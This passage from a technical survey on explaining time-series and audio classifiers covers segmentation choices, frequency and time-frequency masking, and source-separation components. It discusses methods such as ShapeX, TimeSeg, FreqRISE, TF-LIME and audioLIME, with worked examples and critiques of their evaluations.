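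Uniform segments worked well on the air-quality data, and slopes did better on the traffic data. With slopes, the traffic scores were 3.39 for a convolutional network and 9.29 for a recurrent one. The exponential scheme scored 0.55 and 0.62 for the same two networks, worse than chance. For the third traffic model, a plain feedforward network whose forecasts were much poorer, only SAX scored above 1.

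Schlegel and colleagues, who call the results preliminary, suggest that uniform segments suit short inputs and slopes suit long ones. But the long inputs all came from the traffic dataset, so the subject matter could equally explain the difference. To separate the effects of length and subject matter, they would have had to vary the input length within one dataset.

### Is a homogeneous stretch the right unit?

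The argument for change-point segments is that a homogeneous stretch is meaningful to people and the model treats it as a unit, so an explainer should switch the whole stretch on or off together.

In some signals, a stretch of similar values corresponds to a meaningful event. In a log of electricity use, for example, a steady high reading may be an appliance running. But people often name a shape, and a shape can contain several changes. In a heart trace, doctors read the QRS complex, the sharp spike of each beat, as a single event, although its values rise and fall steeply. The squared-deviation cost favours splitting this spike into several segments unless the penalty is high.

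Some models do treat a homogeneous stretch as one thing. Le Nguyen and Ifrim's hand-written classifier counted the cycles in two bursts of a sine wave, so each burst was a natural unit. Other models respond to the change itself. Suppose a model's output is 0.9 if the signal rises by more than 5 between two neighbouring points, and 0.1 otherwise. In the series 1, 1, 2, 2, 8, 8, 9, 9, only the step from 2 to 8 is large enough. With a penalty of 10, the change-point method cuts exactly there. Let the explainer replace removed values with the series average, 5:

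| Signal | Largest rise | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 1 2 2 8 8 9 9 (both segments kept) | 6 | 0.9 |
| 1 1 2 2 5 5 5 5 (second removed) | 3 | 0.1 |
| 5 5 5 5 8 8 9 9 (first removed) | 3 | 0.1 |
| 5 5 5 5 5 5 5 5 (both removed) | 0 | 0.1 |

Each segment has a Shapley value of 0.4. Spreading each value evenly over the segment's time points gives all eight points the same score, so the explanation highlights the whole series. If the explainer instead grouped the fourth and fifth points into one segment and the three points on each side into two others, the middle segment would receive the full 0.8 and the others zero. A change-point method never forms that middle segment at this penalty, because it cuts between the fourth and fifth points.

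The problem can arise with real data. In *SHAPEX*, Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025) explained a classifier of finger-bone outlines with a method that does not use change points. The method gave the highest scores to the transition at the growth plate, the region they say determines bone maturity. In a dataset of hand gestures, it highlighted stretches of decreasing acceleration, which they link to transitions such as sharp turns. Both examples rely on the explanation to show what the model used, so they are weaker evidence than the artificial model above.

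Tran and colleagues tested how much the choice of segments affects explanations. They built two explainers that scored segments in the same way but cut the signal differently. One used LIMESegment's segments. The other started with short, equal segments and merged neighbours, choosing the merges that left the remaining segments most distinct from each other. The merged segments gave more robust explanations than LIMESegment's on 11 of the 12 datasets, but more faithful ones on only 6.

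Their full method, InteDisUX, also checks the model before each merge and rejects any merge that lowers the faithfulness score. This improved faithfulness on all 12 datasets. However, InteDisUX checks its merges with the same reversal test that Tran and colleagues used to evaluate it, so some improvement was to be expected. It also needs the model's gradients, which a black-box explainer does not have.

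### ShapeX and learned shapes

Huang and colleagues argue that statistical change points are unsuitable for explaining a classifier because they may be unrelated to the classes. Their method, ShapeX, uses shapelets, short patterns that help distinguish one class from another. It first learns a small set of shapelets from a training dataset. It trains the shapelets to predict the correct class, resemble real stretches of the signals and differ from one another.

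To explain a new signal, ShapeX slides each shapelet along it and measures the match at every time point. The points where the match exceeds a threshold form a segment. ShapeX then estimates a Shapley value for each segment by running the black-box model with segments kept or replaced by a straight line between their endpoints. To save time, it uses only combinations of segments connected to the one it is scoring.

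A shapelet can span a rise or fall, so ShapeX can keep a transition within one segment. But ShapeX derives its shapelets from the dataset's class labels rather than the black-box model's outputs. The model affects only how the segments are scored after ShapeX has chosen them. If the model relies on a cue that matches none of the shapelets, no segment will represent it.

Huang and colleagues tested ShapeX on four artificial datasets with known patterns and on an electrocardiogram (ECG) dataset with annotated QRS complexes. The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 when the scores rank every marked point above every unmarked one.

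| Dataset | Best of seven earlier methods | ShapeX |
|---|---|---|
| MCC-E | 0.48 | 0.64 |
| MCC-H | 0.64 | 0.81 |
| MTC-E | 0.25 | 0.61 |
| MTC-H | 0.39 | 0.68 |
| Heart traces | 0.66 | 0.72 |

In the two datasets ending in E, the patterns are no taller than the rest of the signal. The TimeX methods, among the strongest earlier ones, did much worse on these datasets than on the H datasets. Huang and colleagues conclude that those methods tend to mark unusually high values. The seven methods did not include LIMESegment or the windowed versions of SHAP, so the table does not compare shapelets with change points. In a separate test on two real datasets, replacing the shapelet segments with segments of equal length made the results worse.

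A check in the ShapeX paper raises doubts about the heart-trace result. It removed the segment step and used the strength of the shapelet match as the importance score. This version does not use the black-box model at all, yet it scored 0.70, close to ShapeX's 0.72 and above every earlier method. It did find far fewer of the marked points, with an average recall of 0.38 compared with 0.70 for ShapeX. A high score in this test therefore shows that a method finds the QRS complex, which a doctor would look at, but not that the model relied on it.

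Huang and colleagues also used 112 public datasets for a test that does depend on the model. They removed the lowest-ranked points first and measured how well the classifier still separated the classes. ShapeX had the best average result at every level of removal, which is better evidence of faithfulness.

ShapeX assesses each shapelet match separately from the rest of the signal. Zhang, Frazzetto and colleagues (2026) point out in *CoLaX* that a spike in a heart trace may mean different things during exercise and at rest. Their method adjusts the strength of each match to the signal as a whole before it forms the segments. On the four artificial datasets, it averaged 0.89, compared with 0.69 for ShapeX. When the adjustments were the same for every signal, its average fell to 0.64. On the heart traces, it scored 0.74 and ShapeX scored 0.72, but ShapeX was ahead on the other two measures.

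### TimeSeg

*TimeSeg* (Kim, Kim and Lee, 2026) defines a good explanation by how much information it shares with the model's prediction. The more they share, the more knowing the explanation reduces uncertainty about the prediction. The method selects a few segments, of any length, that together share the most information with the prediction, and leaves out the rest of the signal.

Testing every possible set of segments would take too long, so TimeSeg trains a second network to pick them one at a time, first the start and then the end. Paper Notes' *TimeSeg* (2026), a summary of the paper, gives the reward for each choice, which can be written as

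R = log p(y | old segments and new one) − log p(y | old segments) − λ · (length of new segment / length of signal)

Here y is the black-box model's prediction for the full signal, and p is the probability the model gives to y when TimeSeg replaces everything outside the selected segments with an average value. The last term discourages long segments, and λ is 0.3 in the main experiments. TimeSeg stops when a new segment reduces the remaining uncertainty, measured as −log p, by 30 per cent or less, or when it has selected five segments.

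Suppose the model gives its original prediction a probability of 0.5 when the whole signal is replaced. The first segment raises this to 0.9, which cuts −log p by about 85 per cent, from 0.69 to 0.11. A second segment raises the probability to 0.92, which cuts the remaining −log p by about 21 per cent, so the search stops. In the experiments, TimeSeg picked an average of about 1.65 segments per signal.

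According to Paper Notes, TimeSeg reached an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.74 on heart traces with marked patterns, against 0.59 for the next-best method. On an artificial dataset built from sequences of patterns, TimeSeg led by only 0.645 to 0.636.

The reward measures whether the selected segments are enough to produce the prediction, not whether the model needs them. *Beyond Sufficiency* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2026) warns that such methods can highlight segments that support a prediction without being essential to it. Suppose a heart trace contains two abnormal beats, and either one is enough for the model to detect a disorder. TimeSeg would select one beat and stop, because the other adds nothing. Removing the selected beat would not change the prediction. Shapley values would divide the credit equally between the two.

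Kim and colleagues checked whether removing the selected segments harmed the predictions. On GunPoint, a dataset of hand movements, the classifier's ability to separate the classes fell by 46 points when these segments were removed, compared with 9 points when the parts selected by the next-best method were removed. The selected segments were therefore necessary as well as sufficient for the prediction in many of those signals.

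### GroupSegment-SHAP and several channels

In a signal with several channels, such as a standard 12-lead electrocardiogram, the channels may change at different times, and a pattern may involve only some of them. NNSegment cuts each channel separately, according to *An Empirical Evaluation of Factors Affecting SHAP Explanation of Time Series Classification*. This allows for different timing, but it splits any pattern that runs across channels.

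*GroupSegment-SHAP* first groups channels that depend on each other, using a measure that also detects non-linear relationships. It does this once for the whole training set. In the heart data, for example, it paired neighbouring chest electrodes. It then looks for change points in each group. For every possible cut, it calculates

MMD² = (average similarity within the left part) + (average similarity within the right part) − 2 · (average similarity between the parts)

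This quantity, the squared maximum mean discrepancy, is large when values on each side of a cut resemble each other more than they resemble values on the other side. It responds to changes in variability and in the relationship between channels as well as in the average, so it can detect the start of an oscillation that the squared-deviation cost misses. The method sets the threshold for a cut by shuffling the data and measuring how large the discrepancy becomes by chance. It repeats the search on each side of the cut until it finds no more change points. A minimum segment length and a maximum number of segments prevent it from cutting at noise.

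Each component is one segment of one group of channels, and its score is an estimated Shapley value. A deletion test measured the total increase in prediction error on four datasets: human movement, electricity transformers, heart traces and share prices. The method beat five other versions of SHAP on every dataset, leading the next best by between 9 per cent (transformers) and 61 per cent (share prices). It also recovered known patterns best in artificial data, but those patterns were segments of channel groups, which may have favoured the method, according to the paper.

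A further test on the transformer data separated the effect of the change points from that of the groups by replacing the change-point segments with the same number of fixed windows, with and without grouping. Higher scores are better.

| | Change-point segments | Fixed windows |
|---|---|---|
| Grouped channels | 25.86 | 23.25 |
| Separate channels | 18.15 | 20.79 |

Change points improved the score by 11 per cent when channels were grouped, but made it 13 per cent worse when channels were separate. The paper uses only the grouped comparison to argue that change points give more faithful units than fixed intervals. The full table supports that claim only for grouped channels on this dataset.

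*GroupSegment-SHAP* also varied the minimum segment length from 4 to 16 time steps on the transformer data. The deletion score ranged from 26.5 to 28.9 and was highest at 10 steps. The paper calls this variation modest, but it is almost as large as the gap of 2.6 between change points and fixed windows in the grouped comparison. Replacing removed values with zeros or noise instead of averages lowered the score by 4 to 5 per cent. These checks measured faithfulness but not whether the highlighted moments moved.

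Another check measured how much the scores varied when the set of background examples was changed ten times, using one signal from each of the four datasets. The *GroupSegment-SHAP* scores stayed very similar on all four signals. WindowSHAP and TSHAP were also fairly stable, and Kernel SHAP, which scored every value separately, varied most. Stable scores may still be wrong, and four signals are too few to show how often the highlighted moments would change in practice.

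## Frequency bands and time-frequency blocks

Time segments cannot separate sounds that overlap. In clip 41 of the SoundLIME study, a singer and instruments sound together for the whole second. Removing a segment removes both, so its score shows when the evidence for the model's prediction occurred but not whether it came from the voice or the instruments. Mishra and colleagues acknowledged this limit and also proposed dividing sounds by frequency, or by both time and frequency.

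The problem also occurs outside audio. In *Time is Not Enough*, Chung, Jo and colleagues (2024) describe two classes whose signals contain different frequencies over the same stretch of time. A time-based explanation highlights that stretch for both classes, so it does not show how the model tells them apart.

### The short-time Fourier transform

The Fourier transform describes a signal as a sum of sine waves. It gives the strength of each wave over the whole signal, but not when the wave occurs. The short-time Fourier transform (STFT) adds timing by analysing one short window at a time:

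X(τ, k) = Σ x(τ + n) · w(n) · e^(−2πikn/N)

Here x is the signal, τ is the start of the window, k is the frequency index and the sum runs over the N samples in the window. The function w usually fades the signal out at both ends of the window. Each X(τ, k) is a complex number. Its magnitude is the strength of the wave at frequency k, and its phase is the point that wave has reached in its cycle. A spectrogram shows only the magnitudes or their squares.

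A window of N samples, recorded at s samples per second, lasts N/s seconds, and its frequencies are s/N hertz apart. A longer window therefore separates frequencies better but locates events less precisely. *FreqRISE* (Brüsch, Wickstrøm and colleagues, 2024) used windows of 455 samples on speech recorded at 8,000 samples per second. The table compares this window with a shorter and a longer one.

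| Window | Duration | Frequency spacing | What it blurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 samples | 10 ms | 100 Hz | The harmonics of a 100 Hz voice |
| 455 samples | 57 ms | 17.6 Hz | Clicks 20 ms apart; notes at 100 and 110 Hz |
| 4,000 samples | 500 ms | 2 Hz | Successive syllables |

Overlapping the windows does not remove the trade-off. Brüsch and colleagues started a new window every 35 samples, or about 4 milliseconds, but each window still summarised 57 milliseconds of sound.

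Wavelet transforms give precise timing at high frequencies and precise pitch at low ones (Frehr, Pelayo and colleagues, 2026, *Learnable Time-Frequency Masks for Explaining Time-Series Classifiers*). *MIX* combines explanations from several wavelet views of the same signal.

### Masking a block and restoring the sound

To use blocks as components, an explainer divides the STFT into a grid of blocks and gives each block an entry in the presence vector. It replaces removed blocks as it replaces time segments, but changes the STFT values X(τ, k) instead of the samples. Filling a block with silence means setting its values to zero. A later section compares other choices.

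If the model takes a waveform, the explainer must convert the altered STFT back into one. The inverse STFT turns each window into a short stretch of sound and adds the overlapping stretches together. Chung and colleagues list three conditions for recovering an unaltered signal exactly: the windows must overlap by half (for the common Hann window), the STFT and its inverse must use the same window function, and the calculation must keep the phase as well as the magnitude. If converting to an STFT and back distorted the signal, the explainer could wrongly attribute the effect of that distortion to a missing block.

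If the model takes a spectrogram, the explainer can skip the inversion to audio. The classifiers that García-Peguinho and colleagues tested discard phase, so its loss cannot affect their outputs. But if a person wants to hear the highlighted blocks, software must take the phase from the original recording or estimate it, and a poor estimate distorts the sound. A mel-spectrogram also merges neighbouring frequencies, and no inversion can fully restore that detail.

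Block edges cause further problems. Because STFT windows overlap, the windows on either side of a removed block still contain some of its sound, and the inverse STFT can put part of it back. Tones also spread across frequencies. Wang, Zhang and Li (2025) demonstrated this in *TF-LIME* with a 50 Hz tone and a brief 80 Hz interference. To remove or preserve one cleanly, they had to mask its neighbouring frequencies too, over its full duration. If an edge cuts through a tone, removing either block leaves part of the tone behind. If the model still detects the tone, neither block receives full credit.

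Masking single frequencies is riskier still. Brüsch, Wickstrøm and colleagues (2024) point out in *FLEXtime* that the Fourier components of a one-second signal lie at whole numbers of hertz. A tone at 50.5 Hz falls between two of them. If the signal isn't tapered with a window, removing both leaves about 19 per cent of the tone's energy in other components.

García-Peguinho and colleagues divided each spectrogram into 25 blocks and tried 32 masks. They repeated this with 300 different sets of block boundaries, which made their results depend less on any one set.

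### SoundLIME's time-frequency experiment

Mishra and colleagues used time-frequency blocks to explain a neural network that detects singing in 1.6-second mel-spectrograms. They divided each spectrogram into six time segments and four frequency bands, giving 24 blocks of about 270 milliseconds each. Their SoundLIME method sampled 2,000 perturbed copies from nearly 17 million possible patterns and selected the three blocks with the largest positive weights.

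In one excerpt, a singer performed with accompaniment for the first 0.9 seconds, then the instruments continued alone. The researchers turned the top three blocks back into sound and heard singing in all of them. The blocks that lowered the singing score, called the negative explanation, all came after the first second. One would expect this from a detector that uses the voice, but the top blocks could also have contained accompaniment.

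The researchers then compared SoundLIME with saliency maps, which use the network's gradients to estimate how a tiny change in each spectrogram cell would affect the output. They kept the cells with a normalised positive gradient above 0.5 and calculated the percentage that fell inside SoundLIME's three blocks. This was 62.5 per cent for the excerpt above. Over 1,349 excerpts, it averaged 46.5 per cent and ranged from below 10 per cent to 100 per cent.

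Three of 24 blocks cover one eighth of the input, so three blocks picked at random would contain 12.5 per cent of the salient cells on average. SoundLIME's blocks contained almost four times that share. Some of that agreement could arise because both methods favour loud regions. A comparison with the three loudest blocks would have tested this. A score of 100 per cent was not always possible. For example, if the salient cells were spread evenly over six blocks, any three could contain only half of them.

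Two explainers can agree because they make the same mistake. They can also disagree without either being wrong, because a tiny change to a cell can affect a model differently from the removal of a whole block. Mishra and colleagues suggest that SoundLIME's linear surrogate may fit poorly where agreement is low. They also found that the selected blocks varied between repeated runs, but varied less when more perturbed copies were used.

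Blocks separate a voice from its accompaniment only where the two occupy different frequencies. A sung note at 200 Hz has harmonics at 400 Hz, 600 Hz and above, and a guitar may produce sound at the same frequencies. Source separation, covered in the next section, divides the sound by instrument instead.

### Frequency bands in timeXplain

In *timeXplain*, Mujkanovic, Doskoč and colleagues (2020) used frequency bands as the components for Kernel SHAP. The bands are narrow at low frequencies, which the researchers considered more informative, and wider at higher ones. To remove a band, timeXplain either filters it out or substitutes the same band from another series. Each band spans the signal's full duration, so its score shows which frequencies mattered but not when.

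Mujkanovic and colleagues also describe how time segments can mislead when a model relies on frequency. Replacing a segment that contains a spike changes the strength of many frequencies. If the model uses one of those frequencies, its output changes and the explainer marks the spike as important, even though the model does not depend on the spike.

One experiment compared explanations of eight types of classifier on 33 datasets. One classifier used only frequency features, and another used features of selected time intervals. The time-based explanations of these two classifiers had a median correlation of 0.56, while most pairs were below 0.40. The two classifiers may have relied on the same events, or the time segments may have hidden a real difference between them. The study did not measure faithfulness, so we cannot tell which is true.

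Tools for frequency-based explanation are still scarce. *Software Frameworks for Explainable AI in Time Series Classification* (2026) reviewed software packages and found only one method that could explain a time-series model by frequency or by time and frequency. Its example is a classifier that distinguishes male from female speakers.

### FreqRISE

FreqRISE adapts RISE, an image explainer that uses random masks but no surrogate model. It masks Fourier or STFT coefficients, turns each masked copy back into a waveform and runs the model. The score of component c is

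R(c) = [ 1 / (M · p) ] · Σ f(zⱼ) · mⱼ(c)

where M is the number of copies, p is the probability of keeping a component, f(zⱼ) is the model's output for copy j, and mⱼ(c) is 1 if that copy keeps the component and 0 otherwise. In effect, the score is the average output over the copies that keep c.

Irrelevant components therefore do not score zero. In the additive three-segment example from the first section, using all eight patterns would give the segments scores of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.6. The order is right, but segment 1 has no effect and still scores 0.5. Brüsch and colleagues dealt with this by setting low scores to zero.

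FreqRISE was first tested on artificial signals made of many sine waves. Each signal's class depended on which of four frequencies it contained. Time segments are unsuitable here because every wave runs through the whole signal. FreqRISE ranked the correct frequencies highest every time, whether the network had trained on clean or noisy signals. Integrated gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which traces an output back through a network's layers, both scored 99 per cent for the network trained on clean signals. For the one trained on noisy signals, integrated gradients scored only 52 per cent and LRP 64 per cent. The test suited FreqRISE because each wave matched a single Fourier component.

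The second test used recordings of spoken digits. One network identified the digit, and another identified the speaker's gender. The table gives the area under the deletion curve, where lower is better.

| Task | Method | Time | Frequency | Time-frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit | RISE / FreqRISE | 0.207 | 0.119 | 0.076 |
| Digit | LRP | 0.144 | 0.128 | 0.134 |
| Digit | Integrated gradients | 0.121 | 0.150 | 0.127 |
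| Gender | RISE / FreqRISE | 0.266 | 0.226 | 0.230 |
| Gender | LRP | 0.231 | 0.235 | 0.228 |
| Gender | Integrated gradients | 0.250 | 0.232 | 0.212 |

Random masking was the worst method in the time domain for both tasks and the best in the frequency domain. Using time-frequency blocks instead of frequency bands alone helped it with digits, which differ in how their frequencies change over time, but not with gender, where the pitch of the voice may be enough.

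Comparisons across the columns need care because deleting a tenth of the time points is a different intervention from deleting a tenth of the spectrogram cells, many of which may be almost silent. Comparing methods within a column is safer. FreqRISE leads clearly for digits in the time-frequency domain but only slightly for gender in the frequency domain.

### Other ways to mask frequencies

FLEXtime, from the same research group, uses band-pass filters to split the signal into frequency bands. It then learns how much of each band to keep, aiming to preserve the prediction with as little of the signal as possible. With bands, a tone does not have to match a single Fourier component. In tests on artificial and real datasets, FLEXtime had the best average rank for faithfulness, robustness and smoothness. Unlike FreqRISE, it needs the model's gradients.

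*What Did the MLLM Hear?* (2026) explains the answers of language models that take audio as input by removing one frequency band at a time from the whole recording and measuring how much the probability of each piece of the answer falls. A separate step locates the evidence in time. With 20 bands and 50 time steps, this takes 20 altered runs instead of the 1,000 needed to remove every block separately. However, removing bands one at a time can miss duplicated evidence, like the two abnormal beats in the TimeSeg example.

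### Does adding frequency improve explanations?

Chung and colleagues built SpectralX, a framework that lets existing explainers mask regions of the STFT. They compared it with the ordinary time-based versions of those explainers on nine public datasets and averaged the scores over three types of classifier, with higher scores being better.

| Explainer | Faithfulness, time | Faithfulness, time-frequency | Robustness, time | Robustness, time-frequency |
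|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.139 | 0.146 | 0.58 | 0.69 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.131 | 0.128 | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| RISE | 0.135 | 0.143 | 0.56 | 0.68 |

Faithfulness barely changed, and the differences were smaller than the variation between classifiers. Robustness improved for all three explainers. The choice of datasets may explain the weak effect on faithfulness. All nine datasets came from the UCR archive, a standard collection of time series. In *On the Necessity of Multi-Domain Explanation*, Rezaei, Halev and Liu (2025) expected few of its datasets to contain frequency features.

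Rezaei and colleagues argue that some predictions need explanations in both time and frequency. A model that forecasts pedestrian numbers, for example, may use both the latest reading and a repeating cycle. In their experiments, time-based explanations of such a model highlighted the last time step, while frequency-based ones highlighted a particular frequency.

To detect these cases, they used a mathematical limit on how compact a signal can be in both domains:

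Nₜ · N_f ≥ N

where N is the length of the signal, Nₜ is the number of time points at which it is not zero, and N_f is the number of non-zero Fourier components. In a signal of 1,000 points, a feature confined to 10 time points must involve at least 100 frequencies. If one explanation highlights only 10 time points and the other only 10 frequencies, they cannot describe the same feature. Real attributions are rarely exactly zero, so the researchers used a version of the limit that tolerates small values.

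Explanations made by removing parts of the input broke the limit in 70 per cent of cases for one neural network that forecast electricity demand. They never broke it for the same type of network on FordA, one of the few UCR datasets in which the researchers thought frequency might matter. Breaking the limit shows that two explanations highlight different features, but it doesn't show that the model uses both.

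LIME broke the limit in most cases, even on artificial signals with only one relevant feature. Rezaei and colleagues attribute this to its complexity penalty. When the relevant feature was a sine wave that spanned the whole signal, a single run of LIME marked only a few scattered points, but combining 100 runs recovered the entire wave.

### Blocks that follow the signal

A regular grid ignores where the sound is. Treating a spectrogram as a photograph can also go wrong. In *Explainability of CNN Based Classification Models for Acoustic Signal* (2025), a study of birdsong, LIME sometimes marked empty regions of the image as important. TF-LIME instead fits its blocks to concentrations of energy:

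1. Find the strongest frequencies in each time window.
2. Group peaks of similar frequency and strength, and split any group that has a gap in time.
3. Widen each group in frequency until its energy falls below a threshold.
4. Divide the rest of the spectrogram into equal blocks.

TF-LIME then masks blocks, inverts the STFT and fits a ridge regression, using dynamic time warping to compute the closeness weights. Wang and colleagues tested it on artificial signals in which any of three tones could appear in either half, giving 64 classes. The table shows the area under the precision-recall curve, including for heart traces. The version of LIME used for comparison treated every spectrogram cell as a separate component.

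| Data | LIME, single cells | TF-LIME |
|---|---|---|
| Tones, little noise | 0.64 | 0.83 |
| Tones, heavy noise | 0.59 | 0.75 |
| Heart traces | 0.38 | 0.49 |

TF-LIME did better on all three, but the comparison does not show that the shape of its blocks was responsible. Merging cells into blocks of any shape would have reduced the number of weights LIME had to estimate from 500 perturbed copies. Comparing TF-LIME with a grid of the same number of equal blocks would have separated the two effects. The artificial test also favoured a method whose blocks follow the signal's energy, because it counted only the tones present as correct, although the network also had to recognise which tones were absent.

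XACT, the method of Frehr and colleagues, learns a mask over STFT or wavelet coefficients instead of fixing blocks in advance. The mask is trained to preserve the prediction, keep few coefficients and avoid abrupt changes between neighbours. An optional penalty discourages the mask from marking nearly silent regions. Like FLEXtime, XACT needs the model's gradients.

In one test, a network identified telephone keypad tones among up to four distracting tones. Each keypad tone was a pair of frequencies in one of ten time windows. On average, 97 per cent of XACT's two highest-ranked cells were correct, compared with 93 per cent for FreqRISE and 84 per cent for LRP. On spoken digits and recordings of brain activity during sleep, no method was best on every measure.

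FreqRISE did well on the sleep data in an insertion test, which restores the highest-ranked parts first and measures how fast the model's confidence rises. The average probability of the correct sleep stage quickly reached 0.95, although the network classified only 80 per cent of the original recordings correctly. Frehr and colleagues see this as a reason for caution, because FreqRISE's scoring rule closely resembles the insertion test. A method can score well by finding parts that push the model towards the correct class, even if the model's original prediction was wrong.

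## Instruments, words and phonemes as parts

An explainer can use components that people already have names for, such as the instruments in a song, the words in a sentence or the phonemes in a word. (Phonemes are a language's basic speech sounds, such as the *d* and *k* in "dark".) Time windows and time-frequency blocks, by contrast, are defined without regard to what a sound is. The claimed advantage of named components is that a listener can hear and name each one, so an explanation can refer to "the drums" or "the word *up*" instead of "0.4 to 0.5 seconds, below 500 hertz".

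Software must first find these components, using a separation model for instruments or a speech recogniser for words. The scores then describe the parts the software produced, which may not match their names.

### audioLIME

In *audioLIME*, Haunschmid, Manilow and Widmer (2020) argued that people should be able to listen to an explanation of a sound. They objected to dividing a spectrogram into rectangular blocks because instruments overlap, and because the harmonics of a single note have gaps between them, so no rectangle contains the whole note and nothing else.

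Their method changes how LIME forms its components:

1. A separation model estimates C sources from the finished mix, for example piano, drums, vocals and bass.
2. audioLIME cuts each source into τ time segments, which gives C × τ components.
3. For each presence vector, it adds together the components that are on.
4. It runs the black-box model on these remixes and fits a linear surrogate.

For a time point t in time segment j, the remix is

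z(t) = Σ z′(c, j) · s_c(t)

where the sum runs over the sources, s_c is the estimated signal of source c, and z′(c, j) is 1 if the remix keeps that source in that segment and 0 otherwise. With a single time segment and the four sources above, the vector (0, 1, 0, 1) gives a remix of drums and bass. A removed component becomes silence, but other sources usually continue through the gap, so most remixes still sound like the same piece of music.

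Haunschmid and colleagues tested audioLIME on two music taggers, networks that give a recording tags such as "rock". FCN takes a 29-second spectrogram, and SampleCNN takes a 3.69-second waveform. They picked 100 songs, 20 for each of five common tags, and made three explanations per song for FCN and 16 for SampleCNN, fitting each surrogate to 16,384 remixes. Then they gave the tagger only the k highest-ranked components and checked whether it still chose the same tag.

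audioLIME's components preserved the tag more often than SoundLIME's. They also beat a baseline of k components picked at random from those with positive weights. The paper plots these rates as curves and gives no exact percentages.

The baseline is demanding because it already leaves out every component that the surrogate scored at zero or below. The comparison with SoundLIME is less even. An audioLIME component covers a source's full frequency range, while a time-frequency block covers only part of the range, so audioLIME may have kept more of the music at the same k. Haunschmid and colleagues also concluded that SoundLIME does not suit models that take waveforms, though later block-based methods such as FreqRISE and SpectralX do handle them.

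### A planted shortcut

*Towards Musically Meaningful Explanations Using Source Separation* reports a stronger test, in which the researchers built a shortcut into the training data for audioLIME to find. They trained networks to tell guitar from piano in two-second clips, with drums in every guitar clip and none of the piano clips. The table gives the networks' accuracy on new clips.

| Test clips | Mixes with bass | Mixes with bass and strings |
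|---|---|---|
| Drums with guitar, as in training | 99.9% | 99.2% |
| Drums with piano instead | 12.6% | 4.6% |

The networks had clearly learned to detect drums. When they predicted "guitar" on the swapped clips, audioLIME ranked drums first more than 99 per cent of the time, both with the true instrument tracks and with two kinds of separation model. On ten untrained networks, the top-ranked source varied at random, as it should. This was an easy test, however, because the shortcut was one whole source.

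The same paper explained a public tagger's predictions for 478 three-second snippets, taken from six songs that the tagger had labelled hip-hop. Vocals contributed most to a high hip-hop score. The explanation could not show whether the tagger used the rhythm of the vocals, their tone or something else. *Bridging Neural Representations and Symbolic Semantics in Audio Classification* (2026) notes more generally that relevant concepts in audio can be rhythmic or timbral patterns as well as sound sources.

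Vocals are a plausible basis for a hip-hop label, but that is weak evidence that the tagger used them. In *On the Veracity of Local, Model-agnostic Explanations in Audio Classification* (2021), Praher, Prinz, Widmer and colleagues criticised researchers for trusting explanations that match human expectations, and included earlier work with audioLIME among their examples.

### Emotion and lyrics

In *Tracing Back Music Emotion Predictions to Sound Sources and Intuitive Perceptual Qualities*, Chowdhury, Praher and Widmer (2021) used audioLIME to investigate a model that misjudged hip-hop. The model estimated valence, or how positive a piece of music sounds. It rated seven qualities, such as melodiousness and rhythmic stability, and then combined the ratings in a linear formula. The formula shows how much each quality contributes to the estimate, so audioLIME was needed only to explain the ratings.

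The surrogates fitted well. Half of them accounted for more than 86 per cent of the variation in a rating across the remixes, and three quarters accounted for more than 78 per cent. A good fit means that the effects of the sources roughly add up, but not that the separation was accurate.

The model, trained on data with little hip-hop, overestimated valence mainly for hip-hop songs. In these songs, rhythmic stability raised the estimate most, and vocals contributed strongly to the rhythmic stability rating. Chowdhury and colleagues suggested that the regular rhythm of rapping had led to the high estimates. They predicted that training on more hip-hop would reduce the influence of rhythmic stability on valence, and retraining the model did reduce it.

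The retraining supports the link between rhythmic stability and valence, but that link came from the model's own formula. The retraining did not test the link that audioLIME supplied, between vocals and rhythmic stability. Altering the rhythm of the vocals and measuring the change in the rating would have tested it.

*MusicLIME* (Sotirou, Lyberatos and colleagues, 2024) extends audioLIME to models that take both a recording and its lyrics. The presence vector has 40 entries for the audio, from ten time segments of four sources, and one entry for each word of the lyrics. A single surrogate scores sounds and words on the same scale. To describe a whole genre, MusicLIME averages each component's absolute weight over the songs where that weight is not zero. The ten highest-ranked features were mostly lyrics for hip-hop, mostly audio for punk, and a mixture for pop.

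This averaging favours rare words. A slang word that occurs in only one song and has a large weight there keeps that weight as its average, whereas the average for drums includes songs in which drums hardly mattered. Also, when the explainer deletes a sung word from the text, the recording still contains it, so the word's importance may be split between the two inputs.

Adding lyrics to the audio raised the models' accuracy from 53.8 to 57.3 per cent for genre, but only from 48.3 to 48.5 per cent for emotion. The small gain for emotion is consistent with the explanations, in which audio features dominated for that task. Sotirou and colleagues left it to later work to test whether people find the explanations useful.

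### Leakage between separated sources

Source separation usually leaves some of one source in another. Suppose a separation model puts 80 per cent of a singer's voice in the vocal source and 20 per cent in the accompaniment, and that two singing detectors respond only to the voice. The first detector's output rises in proportion to the amount of voice, while the second reaches full output as soon as a tenth of the voice is present.

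| Sources kept | Voice present | Proportional detector | Sensitive detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0% | 0.10 | 0.90 − 0.80 = 0.10 |
| Vocals | 80% | 0.74 | 0.90 |
| Accompaniment | 20% | 0.26 | 0.90 |
| Both | 100% | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The Shapley values for the proportional detector are 0.64 for vocals and 0.16 for accompaniment. For the sensitive detector, they are 0.4 each. Neither detector uses the instruments. The scores correctly describe how the output depends on the two separated signals, but they are misleading because the signal labelled "accompaniment" contains some voice.

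Detectors of AI-generated music respond to artefacts that the generator leaves in the sound. In *Detection of AI-generated stems within hybrid human-AI music*, Rigaud et al. (2026) studied songs that combine a human recording with an AI-generated part. They separated the vocals from the accompaniment before running a detector, and found that the artefacts leaked into both. They did not test an explainer, but one that scored separated sources could wrongly attribute the artefacts to the human singer.

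Separation can also lose evidence. In *A Stem-Agnostic Approach to Hybrid AI Music Detection* (2026), a similar detector performed poorly on bass parts because the separation step had discarded some of their energy. An explainer can guard against this by subtracting all the estimated sources from the mix and treating the remainder as one more component. In the drum experiment, this extra component made no difference.

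Some leakage comes from the training data. Separation models learn from recordings of single instruments, but a studio microphone for one instrument may also pick up another, which *The Sound Demixing Challenge 2023* (2023) calls bleeding. The drum experiment avoided bleeding because software had synthesised each instrument separately, so its near-perfect results are a best case. True and estimated sources also gave very similar explanations for the six hip-hop songs, which were real recordings. *Towards Musically Meaningful Explanations Using Source Separation* left a systematic study of separation quality to later work.

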